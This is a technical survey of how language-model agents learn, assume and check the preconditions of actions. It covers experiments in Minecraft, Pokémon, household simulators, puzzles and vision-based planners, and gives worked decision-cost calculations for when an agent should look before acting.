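The last two steps are designed to avoid missing requirements, at the risk of adding superfluous ones. This works in Minecraft because carrying extra materials doesn't prevent the agent from crafting an item. After crafting succeeds, the unneeded materials are still in the inventory, and step 3 drops them from the list.

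This correction doesn't work for tools, because mining doesn't consume a pickaxe. XENON records the best pickaxe the player is carrying. An agent that first mines coal while carrying an iron pickaxe would therefore list an iron pickaxe as a requirement, although a wooden one is enough. Mining coal with the iron pickaxe would keep working, so the agent would have no reason to revise the entry.

Lee and colleagues chose a fixed procedure because the language model often repeated its own mistakes. In one example, the model listed iron ore and a crafting table as the requirements for an iron nugget, and the agent tried to mine the nugget. Players craft nuggets from an iron ingot. The agent already had two ingots, so the attempt failed only because the action was wrong. After receiving the failed attempt and the inventory, the model returned the same list. When prompted separately to explain the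 failure, it attributed the failure to a lack of ore, although the inventory also contained two pieces of iron ore, and then selected mining again.

The experiment compared the methods in a text version of Minecraft with a perfect controller. The scores below are the share of 67 items for which the agent learnt the exact requirements, including quantities. All three versions use XENON's method for choosing actions.

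| What corrects the requirements | Normal rules | Some requirements changed |
|---|---|---|
| XENON's procedure | 97% | 97% |
| The language model | 57% | 30% |
| Nothing | 53% | 13% |

Self-correction barely helped under Minecraft's normal rules. It helped somewhat more when the rules differed, but still did far worse than the procedure. In two versions of the game with imperfect controllers, XENON learnt about 60% and 90% of the lists, while an agent that corrected itself and one that never corrected its predictions both levelled off at around 40%.

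The result was different in a text-based cooking game, where an agent that corrected itself succeeded in 75% of episodes, compared with 9% for one that made no corrections and 100% for XENON. Each cooking action needs only one of six tools, so even a poor diagnosis leaves few alternatives to try. The experiments are good evidence against relying on a small model to repair a long list of requirements when it is told only that something failed. They don't test whether a much larger model would need XENON's procedure.

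An agent can also learn less when it assumes that items require too much. One comparison agent, adapted from an earlier system called ADAM, assumed that every new item required eight units of every material it had used so far. One of those materials was gold, and the weaker controller never collected more than seven units of it in an episode. The agent therefore never attempted a new item, and learnt only about 10% of the requirement lists. With a better controller, it learnt about 60%.

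XENON's own catch-all list caused a similar problem. With the weaker controller, it learnt none of the six items in a group that includes pistons and compasses, because it couldn't gather everything on the list. It learnt five with the better controller and all six with a perfect one. When Lee and colleagues gave XENON the true requirements, it obtained items from this group in 75% of attempts even with the weaker controller, compared with none when it used the list it had learnt.

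### Where the errors come from

None of these studies counts errors by cause, so the evidence for each explanation comes from individual cases and indirect comparisons.

Knowledge carried over from a similar game is the easiest cause to recognise. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes a Gemini agent playing Pokémon Blue, where a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In the later remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard instead wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. The agent spent many hours looking for Tea or trying to give it to the guard, because it had replaced the real requirement with one it could never meet.

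The guard's refusal didn't correct the mistake, because the agent would expect a refusal as long as it had no Tea. The agent's memory probably made matters worse, because the agent wrote its goals and summaries into its own context, where false information could take a very long time to undo. A second Gemini instance reviewed the agent's play every 25 turns to point out errors, but it sometimes contributed to fixations like this one.

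In a second run, the prompt told the model to play as a newcomer and ignore its knowledge of events and item locations. This prevented several mistakes of the same kind but may have hindered the agent at a few critical points. Most of a model's knowledge about a game is useful, so telling it to ignore that knowledge removes good requirements along with bad ones.

Modified games offer a more systematic test. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) includes two fan-made Pokémon games that look and control like the originals but have new regions and rules. In one, the player clears a blocked passage by controlling a Pokémon that eats the dirt, which is impossible in the official games. The altered Minecraft rules also conflict with the model's prior knowledge. Under these rules, the share of requirement lists the agent learnt without correcting the requirements fell from 53% to 13%.

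There is less evidence that models add unnecessary requirements because of what they know about real kitchens. For the task "drink", GPT-4o listed an open freezer and water in a glass as conditions that had to hold at the end, although neither was part of the goal. Li and colleagues attribute this to models confusing intermediate steps with the final goal. Knowledge of how people usually get a drink could also explain the error, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

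Models often get quantities wrong even when they list the right ingredients. The figures above imply that about one in six of Codex's correct ingredient lists had a wrong quantity, as did about two in three of Qwen's. Codex's quantities were off by an average of 2.8 units across all items and 1.5 for tools. An agent can also know the right quantity and still misjudge whether it has enough. *LLaMA Rider* reports that its model often chose badly because it was insensitive to how numbers compare, so its prompt spells out each comparison.

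Other requirements are missing because people rarely state them. When asked for the goal of "serve a meal", every model in Li and colleagues' test specified that the chicken should be on the table instead of on a plate, since people commonly say "put the chicken on the table". For "cleaning sneakers", every model left out that the shoes should be on the floor. Models also omitted the requirement that an agent sitting or lying down stand up before doing anything else. Manuals written for people have the same gaps, and a model that learns from human text will have been trained on many more sentences about drinking milk than about opening the fridge first.

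Requirements from an accurate source can still be out of date. Lee and colleagues gave several agents the correct requirements for ordinary Minecraft, then placed them in a version with altered rules. Agents without a reliable way to revise the requirements obtained few of the goal items. One wrong requirement can block many items, because an agent that can't make a stone pickaxe can't get anything that depends on it.

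Finally, an agent can misread its own failures. If the only feedback is "failed", the cause could be a missing ingredient, too little of it, the wrong action or poor execution by the controller. In another of Lee and colleagues' examples, the agent failed to get charcoal by mining, because players make it by smelting logs. The model gave the explanation "You failed because you already have enough charcoal", then chose to craft the charcoal, which doesn't work either. If an agent stores such an explanation as a rule, one failure can create a superfluous requirement that later successes never correct.

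XENON avoids most of these errors by ruling out every action before it revises an item's list of requirements, but this is slow. With three actions, it takes at least six failed attempts for an item XENON has never obtained. When Lee and colleagues increased the number of actions from 3 to 45, the number of steps XENON needed to learn the lists rose from about 1,400 to 10,000.

### Why no list is complete

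In a game or simulator, a correct and complete list of preconditions exists because someone programmed the rules. The experts' description of 33 VirtualHome actions, for example, contains 99 preconditions. For a real action, however long the list becomes, it is always possible to think of something else that could go wrong. John McCarthy called this the qualification problem in the 1970s. His best-known example is crossing a river in a rowing boat, which requires that the boat has oars, that the oars are unbroken and fit the rowlocks, and that the boat does not leak.

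The same is true of the milk. The four preconditions given at the start are enough in ALFWorld, but in a real kitchen the fridge may have a child lock, the carton may be frozen to the shelf, or the handle may have come off. An agent that tried to rule out every such obstacle would never take the milk. McCarthy's proposed solution, a form of logic called circumscription, lets a program assume that nothing prevents an action except the obstacles its known facts imply. The agent can then check a short list of preconditions, assume the action will work, and drop that assumption if it learns of another obstacle.

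This leaves the practical question of which doubtful conditions belong on the list. Suppose a condition is currently false, and the agent thinks it is a real requirement with probability r. Making it true costs d, and a failed attempt costs c. If the agent treats the condition as required, it pays d. If it tries the action first, it pays nothing when the condition turns out not to matter, and c + d when it does, for an expected cost of r(c + d). Meeting the condition first is therefore cheaper when

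r(c + d) > d

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that it needs an item 20 turns away. If a failed attempt takes one turn and makes the cause clear, trying first adds an average of 0.9 × 21 = 18.9 turns, slightly fewer than the 20 needed to fetch the item. If the agent needs six failed attempts to find the cause, the average rises to 0.9 × 26 = 23.4 turns, and it should fetch the item first. An agent should therefore meet more of its uncertain requirements in advance when it can learn less from a failure.

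In a game such as Crafter, where a failed attempt usually wastes one turn, an agent often does best to keep its list of requirements short and try the action. It can only discover that a doubtful requirement is superfluous by trying without it. A household robot has to be more careful, because some failures can't be undone. Before it puts a glass dish in a hot oven, it should check that the dish is ovenproof, even if it predicts that the dish would probably survive.

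## Conditions the agent cannot see

An agent can know what an action requires but not whether every requirement is met, because one may depend on something behind a door or in another room. The agent can then assume that the condition holds, look first, or choose a plan that works either way. For example, a Minecraft player setting off for a distant village may not know whether it has a crafting table, but can bring the four planks needed to make one.

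### When looking pays

Suppose a household robot is about to make pancakes and needs milk, which should be in the closed fridge. It can start on the batter at once or open the fridge to check. Let p be the probability that there is no milk, L the loss from starting and then having to stop, and c the loss from looking. Assume for now that looking always shows correctly whether there is milk.

If the robot starts at once, it loses L with probability p, which is pL on average. If it looks first, it always pays c but never loses L. When there is no milk, it has to find some elsewhere in both cases, so that cost cancels out. Looking is therefore cheaper when

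pL > c

With L = 10 steps and c = 1 step, the two choices cost the same at p = 0.1.

| Chance of no milk (p) | Cost of failure (L) | Average loss without looking (pL) | Cost of looking (c) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 1 | Look |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | Act |
| 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 1 | Look |

The last row describes a mistake that the robot can't undo, such as using up the only eggs on a batter it can't finish. If that mistake has a penalty of 100, looking is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 1%.

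A plan that works either way has its own drawback, such as the time it takes to collect the spare planks. It is the best choice when that drawback is smaller than both pL and c.

Plans usually depend on several unseen conditions, and the risks add up. If a robot assumes five independent conditions that each have a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With L = 10, a one-step look is worth taking if it covers all five conditions, but not if it covers only one.

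A look can also give the wrong answer. Suppose it detects a missing condition with probability h, but also raises a false alarm with probability f when the condition holds. Each false alarm costs k in needless precautions. For an agent that always acts on what it sees, looking pays when

phL − (1 − p)fk > c

At p = 0.2 and L = 10, a perfect look saves 2 steps on average. With h = 0.85, f = 0.15 and k = 5, the saving falls to 1.7 − 0.6 = 1.1 steps, only slightly more than the one step the look takes. If the agent would do the same thing whatever it saw, looking saves nothing.

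### Planning before the facts are in

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents gain and lose by making assumptions, using 100 problems in each of two text environments. In Coin Collector, the agent knows which of nine rooms holds a coin but not how the rooms connect. In a simplified ALFWorld with five rooms, 15 pieces of furniture and 15 objects, the agent has to move one object to another room without knowing the layout or where anything is.

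The prompt determined how far ahead the agent planned. With one version, the model had to "infer what is missing" and write a complete plan to the goal, then write a new one whenever the environment rejected an action. With another, which included the instruction "Do NOT assume any information", the model had to plan towards a subgoal, such as entering an unexplored room, if it couldn't reach the goal from known facts. A further version let the model choose between the two approaches. In some Coin Collector runs, the models allowed to make assumptions also received ten hints, such as that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of cases.

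The table gives the average number of failed attempts per problem, then the number of calls to the language model. In almost all failed attempts, the environment rejected an action. Every version solved at least 99% of the problems.

| Coin Collector | DeepSeek-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes, no hints | 3.10 / 4.09 | 2.69 / 3.68 | 2.61 / 3.61 |
| Assumes, with hints | 1.47 / 2.47 | 1.51 / 2.51 | 1.62 / 2.62 |
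| Chooses, no hints | 1.08 / 4.07 | 2.16 / 3.63 | 1.18 / 3.96 |
| Chooses, with hints | 1.32 / 2.48 | 1.47 / 2.47 | 1.39 / 2.50 |
| Uses observed facts only | 0.03 / 4.23 | 0.09 / 4.43 | 0.00 / 4.45 |

Without hints, making assumptions about unseen conditions saved less than one call and caused about three more failures per problem. With hints, it saved nearly two calls and caused about one and a half more failures. Making assumptions is worthwhile only if the harm from a failure, beyond the call needed to replan, is equivalent to less than the calls saved per extra failure. That number is 0.05 to 0.3 without hints, depending on the model, and 1.1 to 1.4 with hints.

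In the household problems, the models could use what they already knew about where people keep things. DeepSeek-Flash averaged 2.83 failures and 3.81 calls when it made assumptions, against 1.33 failures and 5.69 calls when it used only observed facts. Qwen averaged 2.67 failures and 3.67 calls with assumptions, against 0.14 and 5.89 without. The two approaches again break even if a failure is as bad as about one extra call, so ordinary knowledge of homes helped roughly as much as the hints.

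The versions that let the model choose come closest to showing what models do by default. With hints, all three models behaved much as they did when told to assume. Without hints, Gemini still assumed often, while DeepSeek and Qwen failed less than half as often as when told to assume. Huang and colleagues didn't vary the consequences of a failure, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model becomes more careful when mistakes are more serious.

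Huang and colleagues also tested agents that write a PDDL description of the world, including any assumed connections, and leave the planning to a conventional program. The models wrote down the more likely connections from the hints much more often than the unlikely ones, and the researchers conclude that the models treat hints nearly as facts. Some of this is unavoidable, because ordinary PDDL cannot express a probability such as 86%, and a plan that must reach the goal has to assume one layout. Picking the most likely layout is therefore reasonable.

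Cases where an assumption overrode an observation are stronger evidence. With hints, Gemini's failures from contradicting a known connection rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem. In some of these failures, the model restored a likely connection it had already found to be absent. The hints were accurate because they came from statistics on the test problems, so the study doesn't measure the damage from wrong hints.

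One compromise is to plan on assumptions at first and switch to observed facts after a set number of failures. With hints, agents that planned this way averaged about 1.0 to 1.1 failures and 2.7 to 3.0 calls. The agents that used only observed facts never received the hints, so the experiment doesn't show how well an agent would do if it used them only to decide where to look first.

### A belief state kept outside the model

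Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, take the job of tracking unseen facts away from the language model. Their engine is a conventional program that stores a probability b(s) for every possible state s of the world. After an action a and an observation o, it updates these probabilities in two steps:

1. It predicts the effect of the action: b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s), where T is the probability that the action turns state s into s′.
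2. It corrects the prediction using the observation: b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) b̄(s′) / η, where Z is the probability of observing o in state s′, and η scales the results so that they add up to 1.

The language model then receives the new probabilities and a fixed description of the task, and chooses an action. It never receives the history of actions and observations.

They tested the engine on Tiger, a standard puzzle with two doors and a tiger behind one of them. Opening the safe door gains 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. The agent has one reading before its first move, so it starts 85% sure. If it then opened the door it thought was safe, it would average 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. A second reading that agrees raises the probability to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or 97%, and opening that door then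 averages +6.7 points. If the second reading disagrees, the agent is back at 50%.

One extra reading is useful only because the agent can keep listening afterwards. If it had to open a door straight away, the reading would be useless, because neither result would give it a reason to switch doors. An agent that listens until one side leads by two readings needs about 1.7 more readings on average and comes out roughly 5 points ahead.

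Without the engine, GPT-4o, the 2024 model used for the tests, opened a door without listening first in all 40 episodes and was right in 32. The result was the same when it kept a summary of its beliefs in words. With the engine, it listened 1.45 times on average and succeeded in 38 of 40 episodes, which is close to what the two-reading rule would achieve.

The engine should make the model's actions more consistent than a text log would. A model that reads its history has to work out the probabilities again at every step, and it may act differently on two histories that support the same belief because they are worded differently. The engine gives the model the same input whenever the belief is the same, and the prompt doesn't grow as the episode goes on.

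The Tiger results don't test that advantage. Chattopadhayay and Halder planned comparisons with six other methods, including ReAct, which keeps a full text log, but had the budget to run only two. Both agents opened a door immediately, so they never built up a history to misread. The experiment does suggest that GPT-4o is more likely to gather evidence when the prompt includes the probabilities.

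Even that gain is uncertain. In a repeat of the same setup, the agent succeeded in 21 of 25 episodes (84%), hardly better than the 80% without the engine. Removing the correction step gave a clearer result. The probabilities then stayed at 50:50, and the agent kept listening until it ran out of time in 23 of 25 episodes, so the model was evidently acting on the numbers it received.

Their other test was a simulated network attack with six machines, each either vulnerable or not, and scans that were wrong 10% to 15% of the time. The average score was −2.8 with the engine, 7.9 with the written summary and −5.4 with only the latest observation. The scores varied too much to rank the three methods, so the results support the paper's claim that the engine improved returns in both environments only weakly for Tiger and not for the network attack.

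The engine also needs tables of T and Z for every state and action, and each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. Six facts give 64 states, and 30 give more than a billion. Chattopadhayay and Halder suggest approximate methods for larger problems, but a household agent would still need estimates of how its world changes and how often its camera is wrong. Their mathematical guarantee covers only the belief, so a language model with perfect probabilities can still choose a bad action.

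### When the memory is out of date

The prediction step matters most when the world changes while the agent isn't looking. Suppose a robot saw milk in the fridge at breakfast, and there is a 10% chance each hour that someone finishes it. After one hour p = 0.1, so with L = 10 and c = 1 the robot gains nothing by checking. After five hours p = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, and checking is clearly worthwhile. A robot whose memory contains only the sentence "there is milk in the fridge" never has a reason to check. Tiger and the network game couldn't test this, because their hidden states didn't change during an episode until the agent opened a door.

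Some agents don't even track changes they make themselves. When DeepSeek-Flash wrote PDDL for Coin Collector using only observed facts, it averaged 1.59 failed attempts per problem, including 1.52 in which the description put the agent in a room it had already left. Huang and colleagues found that the model typically copied the starting location instead of updating it. When the model had the full map from the start, the same mistake caused 30 of its 31 failures.

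*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) tested whether agents notice changes made by someone else. An agent explored three connected rooms containing 12 objects by walking, turning and observing. The experimenters then moved or turned four of the objects and sent the agent back, with its history, to find out what had changed. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 98% or higher when they received observations as text. With images, GPT-5.2 scored 68% on moved objects and 14% on turned ones, and Gemini scored 83% and 24%.

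With images, GPT-5.2 still recorded the old direction for 69% of the turned objects, and Gemini for 51%. In text, the figures were 6% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues call this "belief inertia", but poor vision probably explains some of it. GPT-5.2 identified the direction of a newly seen object only about a third of the time, and a model that can't tell which way an object is facing won't notice that someone has turned it. The text scores are a cleaner test of memory and suggest that both models can replace an old fact when they clearly see a new one.

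The models' records also got worse when nothing had changed. Zhang and colleagues asked the models to write out a map after every step, and compared each object's recorded position with its position in the previous map. Even in text, the position had become less accurate in about a third of these checks. Asking a model to rewrite its whole memory at each step may therefore damage facts it had recorded correctly.

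### Looking too little, or in the wrong places

The same benchmark tests how well agents choose what to look at. The models either explored rooms themselves for up to 20 steps or read the record of a simple program that had explored the same rooms. In both conditions, they then answered questions about the layout.

| Score on the questions | Text, own exploration | Text, program's record | Images, own exploration | Images, program's record |
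|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 90% | 46% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82% | 87% | 57% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 74% | 30% | 43% |

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 often stopped exploring while it was still uncertain about the layout. Stopping early can't fully explain why it scored lower when it explored for itself, because in text it took 11.4 steps on average, yet it scored 84% when it read a record of only about nine steps. It also tended to go through each new door immediately, leaving rooms half explored. Gemini usually turned to scan a room before leaving, and its score dropped less when it did its own exploring.

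Other studies find that agents settle too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose which of two other agents to give a task to, 50 times in a row. Across 30 such runs, the language models usually settled on one partner within the first few rounds and never reconsidered, and in many runs they had picked the worse one. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an agent in ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science tasks, that failed to turn on a red light bulb because it never found the bulb.

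The evidence is mixed. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) compared five models in a game with separate actions for scanning and measuring. The models generally gathered information early and then moved towards the goal, though the amount they gathered differed sharply. Some models may therefore gather enough information when the environment provides explicit actions for doing so.

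*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) attributes the gaps in agents' knowledge mainly to too little exploration, and less to trouble recalling what they have seen. It says agents explore too little because developers optimise them to finish tasks in as few steps as possible. In terms of the rule above, such an agent has learnt to count c on every step, while looking helps only in tasks where an assumption would have been wrong.

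One remedy is to reserve steps for exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) points out that a ReAct agent chooses every action with the goal in mind and has no mechanism for using steps to learn what it doesn't know. In the paper's alternative, the agent first explores without a goal, then summarizes the layout, the preconditions it discovered and the actions that failed, and only then receives its task. Exploration uses steps on facts that may turn out not to matter, so it should be most useful when the agent has many tasks to do in the same place.

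Another remedy is to reward the agent for trying what it has neglected. Paul (2023), in *Sequential Planning in Large Partially Observable Environments guided by LLMs*, built a ScienceWorld agent that adds a bonus to its estimate V(s) of how good each state is:

V(s) + C√(ln N / nₛ)

Here nₛ is the number of times the agent has visited the state, N is the number of times it has visited the states leading there, and C sets the size of the bonus. A state that the agent has rarely visited gets a larger bonus, so the agent eventually returns to it. In the delegation experiment, a simple program that follows the same principle mostly chose the better partner but occasionally tried the other.

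### A puzzle with hidden locks

Sometimes an agent can learn what an action requires only by trying it. Zenkri and Brock (2026) studied this in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, using a mechanical puzzle called a lockbox. It has four moving parts, each with two positions, and whether one part can move depends on the positions of the others. The agent can see the parts but not the mechanism that links them. It picks a part, and a robot arm tries to move it. The agent has 20 moves to free the target part.

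OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, had ten trials with each of three inputs: colour images, colour images with depth, and an exact written list of the parts' positions. It solved eight of ten trials with every input and was fastest with the colour images, although the exact list should have been the easiest because it leaves nothing to misread. It had solved eight trials by move 11 with colour images and by move 15 with the exact list. A hand-written strategy modelled on human problem-solving solved all ten trials, the first eight by move 9.

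Zenkri and Brock suggest that o1 benefited from its mistakes. It misjudged the result of a move 22% of the time with colour images and 5% of the time with the exact list. They argue that an agent that correctly sees that nothing has moved may keep trying the same sequence, while one that wrongly thinks something has changed may try something else.

To test this, they built a simulated lockbox with written positions and deliberately misreported the result of each move with a fixed probability. They switched to GPT-4o, which was cheaper, and ran 30 trials at each of seven error rates. The model solved 23% of trials when the reports were accurate. Its success rate peaked at about two-thirds when 40% of the reports were false, then fell at higher error rates. Repeated sequences of three or more moves were also least common at the 40% error rate.

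With 30 trials per error rate, the rise from 23% to about two-thirds is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also odd, because at a 50% error rate each report would be no better than a coin toss. GPT-4o therefore did best when its feedback carried almost no information, which suggests that it used accurate feedback poorly. Zenkri and Brock don't include a player that picks parts at random, which would have been a useful comparison.

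The link to repetition is weaker. The reported correlation between repeated sequences and success is −0.69, but a trial that succeeds early also ends early, which leaves less time for repetition. Some negative correlation would therefore appear even if repeating moves did no harm.

The simulation also doesn't explain the robot results very well. o1 was slower with the depth images, where it misjudged 27% of moves, than with plain colour images. If misjudged moves helped, it should have done at least as well with the depth images. With only ten trials per input, though, the order of the three inputs may be due to chance. Zenkri and Brock present the simulation as evidence for a plausible mechanism, not as a direct explanation of what o1 did.

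Other work supports the narrower claim that agents get stuck repeating themselves and that this hurts their performance. *TIDE* (2026) finds that agents keep attempting actions that have already failed, and that across four models more repetition is associated with worse results. Poor memory explains at most part of this, because *DeLoop* (2026) reports that loops persist even when the agent's summary is designed to keep its past actions.

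*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) provides the best evidence that repetition causes failures, because it reduces repetition directly. It trains agents with a penalty for actions that reveal nothing new about the state. In ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop, the trained agents repeated themselves much less and completed their tasks more successfully. This improvement did not involve any false observations. The agents used small models, though, and larger ones may repeat themselves less to begin with.

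## Checking preconditions from camera images

An agent can misjudge a condition even when it is in plain view. In the lockbox experiment, o1 misjudged its moves more often from images than from a written list of positions. An agent with a camera has to infer facts such as "the fridge is closed" from the image before it can check them against its list of requirements.

The usual method keeps the formal list of preconditions and turns each one into a yes-or-no question about the current image. A vision-language model answers the questions, and its answers update the state that a classical planner uses.

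### One question per condition

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2023) built an early system of this kind, TPVQA, in *Grounding Classical Task Planners via Vision-Language Models*. It combines a planner that has a PDDL description of every action with ViLBERT, an older vision-language model trained to answer questions about photographs.

The action place_on(A, B), for example, has the preconditions in_hand(A) and near(B). Before the robot puts bread on a plate, a program fills in two templates and sends ViLBERT the questions "Is the bread in a robot's hand?" and "Is there a plate in the image?" along with the robot's current view. The second question is a weaker test than near(B), because a plate can be visible from across the room.

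Zhang and colleagues use the action wash(plate) to show how the answers change a plan. The planner assumes that every earlier action worked, so its state contains in_hand(plate). The model detects no plate in the robot's hand, so the program deletes that fact. From the corrected state, the planner makes a new plan that begins with going to the table, where the planner's problem description places the plate. After each action, TPVQA checks for the effects in the same way, and the robot repeats the action if they are missing.

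ViLBERT often gave contradictory answers, for example that an apple was both on the table and in the robot's hand. TPVQA therefore replans only if a majority of an action's preconditions appear unmet. This prevents replanning over a single wrong "no", but also over a single correct one. Taken literally, the rule lets the robot execute place_on with an empty hand as long as the plate is in view.

ViLBERT's accuracy depended heavily on how the questions were worded. Across three household tasks, it was right 53% to 70% of the time about individual preconditions, but only 33% to 58% of the time when asked whether the action was possible. For effects, it was right 60% to 79% of the time about individual effects and 30% to 47% of the time about whether the action had succeeded. "Is the plate clean?" is a question about the picture, while "Was wash plate successful?" also requires the model to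 infer what success would look like.

In a simulation that used real and generated photographs, TPVQA completed the most tasks. A planner with no camera completed more tasks than the two systems that asked about actions by name. A checker that is wrong more than half the time is worse than no checker, because it makes the robot repeat steps that worked and carry on after steps that failed.

### Before the action and after it

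*DKPROMPT* (Zhang, Altaweel and colleagues, 2024) presents the successor system, which uses GPT-4 and lets it answer "skip" when it is uncertain. A "skip" leaves the planner's state unchanged. Suppose the robot is about to take a cup from a cabinet whose door has opened only halfway. Asked whether the cabinet is open, GPT-4 answers "no". It also answers "no" when asked whether the cup is in view, and "skip" when asked whether the cup is inside. The planner still records the cup as inside the cabinet and has the robot open the door again.

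DKPROMPT checks images only for facts that its designers considered visible. The simulator reports whether the robot's hand is empty and what it holds. The system treats some other conditions, such as a cup being full, as always true, so it can't detect a cup that failed to fill.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on five household tasks whose initial plans had 4 to 12 steps, in a simulator where actions sometimes failed. They compared it with five other methods:

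- GPT-4 writing the plan itself, which succeeded least often.
- A classical planner with no camera, which came second to last.
- A classical planner that asked, before each action, whether the action was possible.
- A classical planner that asked, after each action, whether it had succeeded, which did better than asking beforehand.
- A classical planner that asked both questions.

DKPROMPT did best, with an average success rate of 66.5%. The table shows what happened when it kept only one of its two checks.

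| Task | Both checks | Effects only | Preconditions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boil water in the microwave | 66.7% | 50.0% | 17.6% |
| Bring in empty bottles | 90.0% | 93.8% | 75.0% |
| Cook a frozen pie | 60.9% | 26.7% | 35.0% |
| Halve an egg | 75.0% | 66.7% | 55.0% |
| Store firewood | 40.0% | 28.0% | 20.0% |
| Reported average | 66.5% | 53.0% | 41.5% |

The five figures in the last column actually average 40.5%. Judging from the percentages, each task was probably run about 20 times, which is too few to be confident that checking effects works better than checking preconditions. On the pie task, checking preconditions worked better.

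A trial on a real robot arm shows why it helps to check both preconditions and effects. The arm picked up a blue container, which slipped out of the gripper before the next action. Checking the pick-up's effects could not have caught this, because the pick-up had worked. The next action required the container to be in the robot's hand, and the answer to the question about that precondition was "no". Later the arm tried to pick up a toy aubergine and missed. The effect check showed that the toy was still on the table, and the arm tried again.

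An effect check covers what the last action should have changed, while a precondition check covers everything the next action needs, including facts established many steps earlier. If a plan ends with closing the fridge, only the effect check can reveal that the door was left ajar, because no later action has a precondition that would expose the error. The effect check also finds some errors earlier. Without it, a robot that drops a bottle in the garden would discover this only when it tried to put the bottle down indoors.

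The experiment somewhat favours effect checks, because only the robot's own actions could change anything in the simulator. In a home where people move things between steps, precondition checks would have more unmet preconditions to detect.

### Answering questions or making the plan

GPT-4 did worst in that comparison when it planned by itself. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with many more problems and models, and the result depended on the domain.

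The first domain is a photorealistic version of Blocksworld. Its one action moves a block to the top of another column, and requires that the block have nothing on top of it and not already be in that column. The second is a simulated household in which a robot has seven actions, such as grasping an object or opening a container, for tasks like sorting books and packing food. Each domain has 25 problems at each of three difficulty levels. In Blocksworld, the shortest plans take 3 to 5 moves at the easiest level and up to 15 at the hardest. Those in the household are similar in length.

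In one setting, the model only answers questions. It first answers whether each possible fact is true, such as whether the red block is on the blue one, and a classical planner computes a plan from the answers. The model then checks each action's preconditions before it and its effects after it. If a check fails, the model answers the questions about all the facts again and the planner computes a new plan. In the other setting, the model receives the picture, the goal, the available actions and a record of which earlier actions failed. It writes a whole plan, but the agent carries out only the first action before the model writes a new one.

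In the household setting, the image shows only part of the scene. The questions cover what is visible, and the simulator supplies the rest of the starting state. The planning model gets similar help as text, including where to find hidden objects.

This table gives the share of each domain's 75 problems that five of the models solved without writing out their reasoning.

| Model | Blocksworld, answers questions | Blocksworld, plans | Household, answers questions | Household, plans |
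|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 13% | 5% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 11% | 5% | 59% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 83% | 16% | 4% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 36% | 1% | 4% | 51% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 7% | 9% | 5% | 51% |

Blocksworld goals are arbitrary arrangements, so everyday knowledge does not help in planning them, and the questions about the image are fairly easy. Household tasks require more and harder questions for each action, but the planning model can draw on what it has learned about how people put away groceries. It can also propose a sensible next step when the image is unclear.

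When Merler and colleagues gave InternVL3.5 38B blank images and left the text unchanged, it still solved 24% of the household problems as a planner, and its success rate at the simplest level rose from 44% to 64%. When it was used to answer questions instead, its score fell to zero in both domains. For this model at least, the household planning scores measure what it can do with the goal, the written hints and the failure messages, and are little evidence of whether it can see that a drawer is open.

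This probably also helps explain why planning came last in the DKPROMPT experiment and first here. ViPlan's planning model replans after every action and receives information about which attempts failed. It still makes precondition errors. In one Blocksworld run, it alternated between trying to move a yellow block that wasn't free and trying to move a green block into the column it was already in.

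The question-based method works as intended when the answers are accurate. In a version of Blocksworld where each action had a 10% chance of failing, InternVL3.5 38B solved 85% of the problems, about the same as without failures.

Merler and colleagues also tried giving the model a memory. After a failure, the prompt includes the model's earlier answers about the same picture and one of three messages, depending on what went wrong.

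**The model can judge an illegal action legal.** Suppose the goal is to have two windows open, and one already is. If the model says the open window is closed, the agent tries to open it and fails. The picture hasn't changed, so the model may give the same answer again and the agent may repeat the attempt indefinitely. The message says that one or more of the earlier answers were very likely wrong.

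A model's mistake about an image can make the planner reject a legal action. For example, an orange block is at the top of its column, but the model reports that it isn't. The planner drops a move that would have worked and may then find no plan. The message can indicate only that rejecting the action might have been a mistake. As with a superfluous requirement, the agent never attempts the action, which would have exposed the error.

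An action may fail because of a precondition outside the picture, even when the model answered every question correctly. The message includes this possibility so that the model doesn't necessarily treat its answers as wrong.

The paper gives no count of how often each case occurred. Using the memory to tell a model that it had probably misread a picture made little difference overall. The five models that Merler and colleagues tested with the memory solved 47% of the Blocksworld problems both with and without it, and their household score rose from 4% to 5% with it.

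### How errors compound

If each answer is right with probability q, and errors are independent, the probability that n answers are all right is

qⁿ

At 95% accuracy per question, 20 answers are all correct only about 36% of the time. In ViPlan's Blocksworld, an action involves seven questions on average, and a problem can need up to 120 correct answers.

| Accuracy per answer | 7 answers | 20 answers | 120 answers |
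|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 98% | 87% | 67% | 9% |
| 99% | 93% | 82% | 30% |

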